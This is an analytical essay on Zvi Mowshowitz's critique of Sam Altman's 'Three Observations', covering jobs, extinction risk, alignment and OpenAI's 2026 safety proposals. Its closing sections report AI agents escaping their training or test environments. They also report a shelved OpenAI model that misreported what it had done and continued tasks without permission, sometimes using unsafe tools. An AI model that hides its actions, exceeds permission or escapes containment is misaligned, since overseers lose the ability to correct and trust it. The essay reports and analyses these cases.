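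This weakens Mowshowitz's claim that only international coordination would help, at least for work such as nursing that people do and sell locally. It weakens the claim less for software, which foreign rivals can supply over the internet. It also doesn't justify OpenAI's remark, because Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson want to change the direction of the whole industry, while OpenAI offered only its own good intentions. Acemoglu also agrees with Mowshowitz that AI is heading the wrong way by default.

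OpenAI has since moved towards Mowshowitz's conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that in September Pachocki called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. These proposals concern the pace of AI development rather than the replacement of workers, but they imply that one company's restraint is not enough.

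### Capital, labour and jobs

Altman deserves credit for admitting that AI could upset the balance between capital and labour, and that this might need early intervention. He offers two possible remedies, a compute budget and cheaper AI.

If an agent can do a job as well as a person, employers have little reason to pay the person more than the agent costs. At Altman's tenfold yearly fall in price, an agent that costs $50,000 a year now would cost $500 in two years. This would help people who buy the agent's work and hurt those who compete with it. A compute budget could give those competing workers another income if they could sell or rent out their share, but Altman does not say whether they could.

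OpenAI has since become more specific. Its 2026 policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", proposes a public wealth fund and higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder. Mowshowitz dismissed this "new deal" in *OpenAI #16* with the words "No deal". OpenAI takes a more hopeful view in *The Participation Economy*, in which agents give individuals skills they could once get only by joining or hiring an organisation. Such an agent complements someone starting a business but substitutes for the specialist they no longer need to hire.

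OpenAI's evidence on jobs is reassuring but does not settle the dispute. Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025) describes an OpenAI study of how people used ChatGPT, which found that ChatGPT's economic value came mainly from supporting decisions. But people who ask a chatbot for advice are still doing the work themselves, so the study has little bearing on agents. In The Standard's *OpenAI economist avers AI does not replace human labour*, Chatterji says that the job losses people once feared have not appeared, citing software development as an example. PYMNTS reports that Altman, too, said in May 2026 that he had been wrong about AI's effect on employment.

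If agents turn out like Altman's junior co-worker, they may replace beginners while making the people who supervise the agents more productive. Total employment could then stay steady for years even if young workers are harmed. Companies that stop hiring juniors may also later run short of people able to supervise the agents, because experienced engineers start out as beginners.

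## Risk: what the essay says and what it omits

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the essay is that Altman once understood that machines smarter than people could end human existence, and now pretends not to.

### Altman's earlier warnings

The first half of the complaint is easy to document. In 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a program pursues whatever its "fitness function" rewards, often in ways nobody predicted, as he had learned as a student. Resources that people now use could serve most goals, and surviving would help a system achieve many of them. A capable enough system might therefore, he reasoned, wipe us out without malice and with hardly any concern for us, much as we wash bacteria off our hands.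 He also criticised people who admitted the danger but assumed it was very far off, calling this "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

As head of OpenAI, Altman was just as blunt. Bove (2023) reported his view that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us".

That May, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 sentence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows that Altman talked at length about jobs, called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", and did not correct the senator. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then said he doubted that jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it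 could go "quite wrong", but he still did not mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

One of Mowshowitz's jokes refers to the hearing. Just after his line about the nuclear bomb and the nightlife, he adds that Blumenthal must have been right, and that by "existential" Altman did mean the effect on jobs. The 2015 post does not mention employment.

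It is harder to show that Altman was pretending. Platformer's 2026 column *Sam Altman's second thoughts* says he has talked about the risks consistently, and reports that in 2025 he also compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. He might also have become less worried for good reasons. For example, chatbots learn largely from human writing and do not start out with the goal of surviving and reproducing that he imagined in 2015. But he makes no such argument in *Three Observations*. Having publicly warned of extinction, he owes readers an explanation for leaving the warning out when he describes the same technology ten years later.

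### Value as a measure

Mowshowitz objects to "socioeconomic value", the measure used in Altman's third observation, for a similar reason. The phrase covers things like income, health and better products. Economists can weigh such gains and losses because people survive to enjoy the gains and recover from the losses. Suppose a new system has a 99% chance of adding $100 trillion to the world economy and a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected gain is $99 trillion if the deaths are left out, and there is no market price with which to include them. Economic output also doesn't measure who is in charge, and it could still grow enormously if AI systems ran every farm and factory for their own purposes.

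Altman could reply that he was writing about economics and so used an economic measure. That is fair if he is only predicting that investors will keep spending, and he may well be right, since they respond to expected profits. But if he also means that they should keep spending, he has left out the strongest reason anyone has given for stopping.

### The clear road

Mowshowitz accuses Altman of lying in the sentence "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear". Whether the sentence is false, let alone a lie, depends on which goal "the road" refers to.

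Altman claims that scaling leads to more capable systems, and progress since the essay has supported him. But the mission he opens with, AGI that benefits all of humanity, also requires alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Nobody in February 2025 knew how to do this reliably for systems far more capable than the people checking them.

The surrounding text supports both readings. The essay is mostly about capability and its effects, so capability is the natural subject. But Altman then turns directly to public policy and collective opinion as the matters still to settle. A reader who follows him will either not think of alignment or assume that it is among the technical matters that look clear. Mowshowitz reads it the second way and tells Altman not to pretend that his technical problems are solved.

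Altman's next long essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), helps to decide between them. In it he wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit", but also that the safety issues still needed solving, "technically and societally". He could evidently think the path was lit while regarding alignment as unfinished, so he probably had capability in mind in February as well. If so, he believed what he wrote in February and was not lying, but he was still misleading, because a newcomer who read only that essay would not learn that alignment was an unsolved technical problem.

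### Who will dislike what

In the main sentence of the safety passage, Altman expects some "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety" to be unpopular, but wants the overall trend to be towards individual empowerment.

Mowshowitz reads Altman's sentence about unpopular safety decisions as an announcement that OpenAI will push on to AGI against the public's wishes, because otherwise China wins. But Altman most likely means restrictions, such as models that refuse certain requests or that OpenAI holds back. He begins the sentence with "while", so he is conceding the unpopular decisions before making his main point, which favors individual empowerment. They would only be a concession if they limited that empowerment. The previous sentence, about trade-offs between safety and empowerment, also fits this reading. Only the word "decisions" supports Mowshowitz's reading, since releasing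 a risky system is also a decision related to safety. But Altman pairs it with "limitations", which doesn't describe a risky release well.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Mowshowitz also posts his work, agrees that Altman means restrictions but distrusts them. The commenter expects OpenAI to refuse requests, withhold its latest models and keep information about them secret, all in the name of safety, so that the public gets angry at AGI safety rather than at Altman. The guess about the restrictions is a good one. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published two days before the essay, lists refusals and limiting access to trusted users among the company's safety measures. The guess about Altman's motive has no support in the text, since a company can withhold a dangerous model for safety's sake and also find it convenient to do so.

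The plain reading is the best of the three. OpenAI could still be defying the public without Altman announcing it. Platformer cites a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and superintelligence would be mostly harmful. It also reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill on AI safety standards and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. Mowshowitz's case would be stronger if he had argued from the company's conduct instead of from this sentence.

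Altman's essay does not mention China. It describes authoritarian governments using AI to control "their population through mass surveillance and loss of autonomy". An American company could not stop governments from using AI against their own citizens just by reaching AGI first. Mowshowitz seems to have read the race with China into the passage because of OpenAI's other statements, and he had good reason to suspect that Altman had it in mind.

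A different weakness of the passage is that Altman offers only two likely paths, individual empowerment and authoritarian control. The world could easily get both, because if everyone can afford AI, a secret police force can afford to use it on every message it intercepts. It could also get neither, if power ends up with a few companies or with the AI systems themselves. Some of the people AI empowers will want to attack power grids or make pathogens, which is partly why OpenAI tests its models for cyber and biological risks. Democratic governments could restrict such uses without spying on everyone.

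Later in the same post, Mowshowitz shows where this sort of choice can lead. He describes people who say that any effective coordination on AI would be tyranny, and that tyranny is the worst risk of all, while everyone runs with closed eyes into "whirling blades of death". Altman does not go that far, but anyone who accepts his two paths will tend to see strong rules on AI as a step down the wrong path.

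### Loss of control

Neither path includes the possibility that humans lose control of AI, and Altman does not mention extinction. His closest phrase is "loss of autonomy", which he applies to citizens under surveillance. This criticism holds however one reads the sentence about unpopular decisions.

Mowshowitz exaggerates when he says that Altman promises wonders "with no dangers in sight". Altman brings up surveillance, inequality and the balance between capital and labour, and Mowshowitz himself complains that Altman admits to some dangers and means to go ahead anyway. But the dangers Altman describes all come from some people using AI to control others or gaining much more from it than others do. He never considers that the AI itself might act against everyone's wishes.

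The best defence of Altman is that he presented his three claims as observations about economics, and did not need to repeat what OpenAI had just said about safety elsewhere. OpenAI's update for governments at the Paris summit describes a "Preparedness Framework" for scoring each model's risks, including autonomy, before and after safety measures. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after those measures was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. A committee of the board could delay major releases.

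The defence would be stronger if Altman had kept to economics, but he also wrote about safety, tyranny and what people will be capable of in 2035, and he did not refer to the update. Readers would also have learned little from the update about the danger that worries Mowshowitz. In it, OpenAI lists autonomy as a risk category without explaining what might go wrong, and never mentions loss of control or extinction. One sentence in the essay acknowledging the danger would have answered the charge that Altman was silent about it.

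### Alignment as step one

Altman wrote such a sentence four months later in *The Gentle Singularity*. The title refers to a point at which AI progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Near the end, Altman suggests solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He defines solving alignment as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems will act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which predicts what will keep people scrolling and shows it to them at the expense of what they want in the long run.

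Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* praised Altman for not dismissing alignment. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described the essay's message as "all upside", which ignores the passage on alignment. Jackson, in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, noticed a more important gap. Altman had not made clear whether these problems must be addressed before anyone pushes ahead with superintelligence. Altman's list puts alignment before wide distribution, but he does not say that alignment has to come before building superintelligence.

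In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing his thoughts but argues that the two steps of his plan contradict each other. If everyone's AI acts on what people collectively want, individual users cannot have much freedom, and if it does what each user wants, it may not serve the collective. Altman leaves it to society to set the bounds on that freedom and says the sooner that conversation starts the better, but Mowshowitz complains that Altman declines to join it. He accepts that Altman has a strong reason not to propose detailed social policies yet, because anyone who takes sides early on a painful trade-off invites attack.

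Altman also counts on society being resilient and quick to adapt. Mowshowitz replies that people cannot adapt to something that kills them.

The argument over social media feeds is the most useful part of the exchange. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who thought Altman's use of feeds as an example gave the wrong impression. Lifland worried less that a superintelligence would serve only short-term goals than that nobody would be able to align it with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, another AI safety researcher, found Altman "wildly optimistic" but thought he had the right target. Mowshowitz adds that feeds already serve the companies that run them, and that engineers know how to make them serve users far better but the companies choose not to. Feeds therefore show what happens when a developer has the wrong incentives. A developer with perfect incentives might still not know how to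 align a superintelligence, so Altman's example makes the problem look easier than it is.

A short blog post can't reasonably be expected to solve alignment, but Altman could have said what OpenAI would do if it became able to build superintelligence before it knew how to align it. Jackson had found that question unanswered, and Altman did not answer it clearly until late 2026.

### What Altman and OpenAI did in 2026

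In April 2026, after a man threw a firebomb at his house, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", Platformer reports. By July he was optimistic again. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that we are now in the singularity and that superintelligence will be "hugely positive". During the year, AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere got out of the closed environments where developers were training or testing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed Brian Jackson, a research director, about one such case. Jackson pointed out that the agent was still trying to complete a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. Containment failed in that case, but OpenAI did not suffer the lasting loss of control that Mowshowitz fears.

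*Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September Altman named the two risks he considered biggest, a dangerous concentration of power and losing control of alignment. He had left the second out of *Three Observations* nineteen months earlier.

Two weeks later OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to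 continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

If Altman did mean to include alignment when he called the road clear, this is strong evidence against him, because the same model became more capable but less aligned. Both faults also matter for control, since people cannot correct an agent's mistakes if it hides them. But OpenAI's tests found the faults before release, and the company gave up a product because of them, although Mowshowitz had portrayed Altman as someone who would let no danger stop him.

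On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future to build it. In February 2025 Altman had treated safety and empowerment as a trade-off, but he and Brockman now argued that keeping people empowered and in control was a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes.

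*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles OpenAI proposed. The first is that AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold of capability. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might show that a model had reached a threshold, but not whether the safeguards worked.

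They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As in *The Gentle Singularity*, they left the hardest question to society, which here was how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that the head of a leading AI company should worry about the pace as if he could do nothing about it.

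Landymore's joke is a little unfair, because Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that doing so hurt its competitive position. Downes makes the better point that, until someone sets a number and enforces it, OpenAI can drop the limit whenever it wants.

Thresholds may also miss dangerous abilities. In *AI #197*, published three days after the proposal, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed recent advances in breaking codes and warned that AI will gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". He was not writing about Altman there, but the warning is a problem for any plan that relies on a single score to show when a model has become dangerous.
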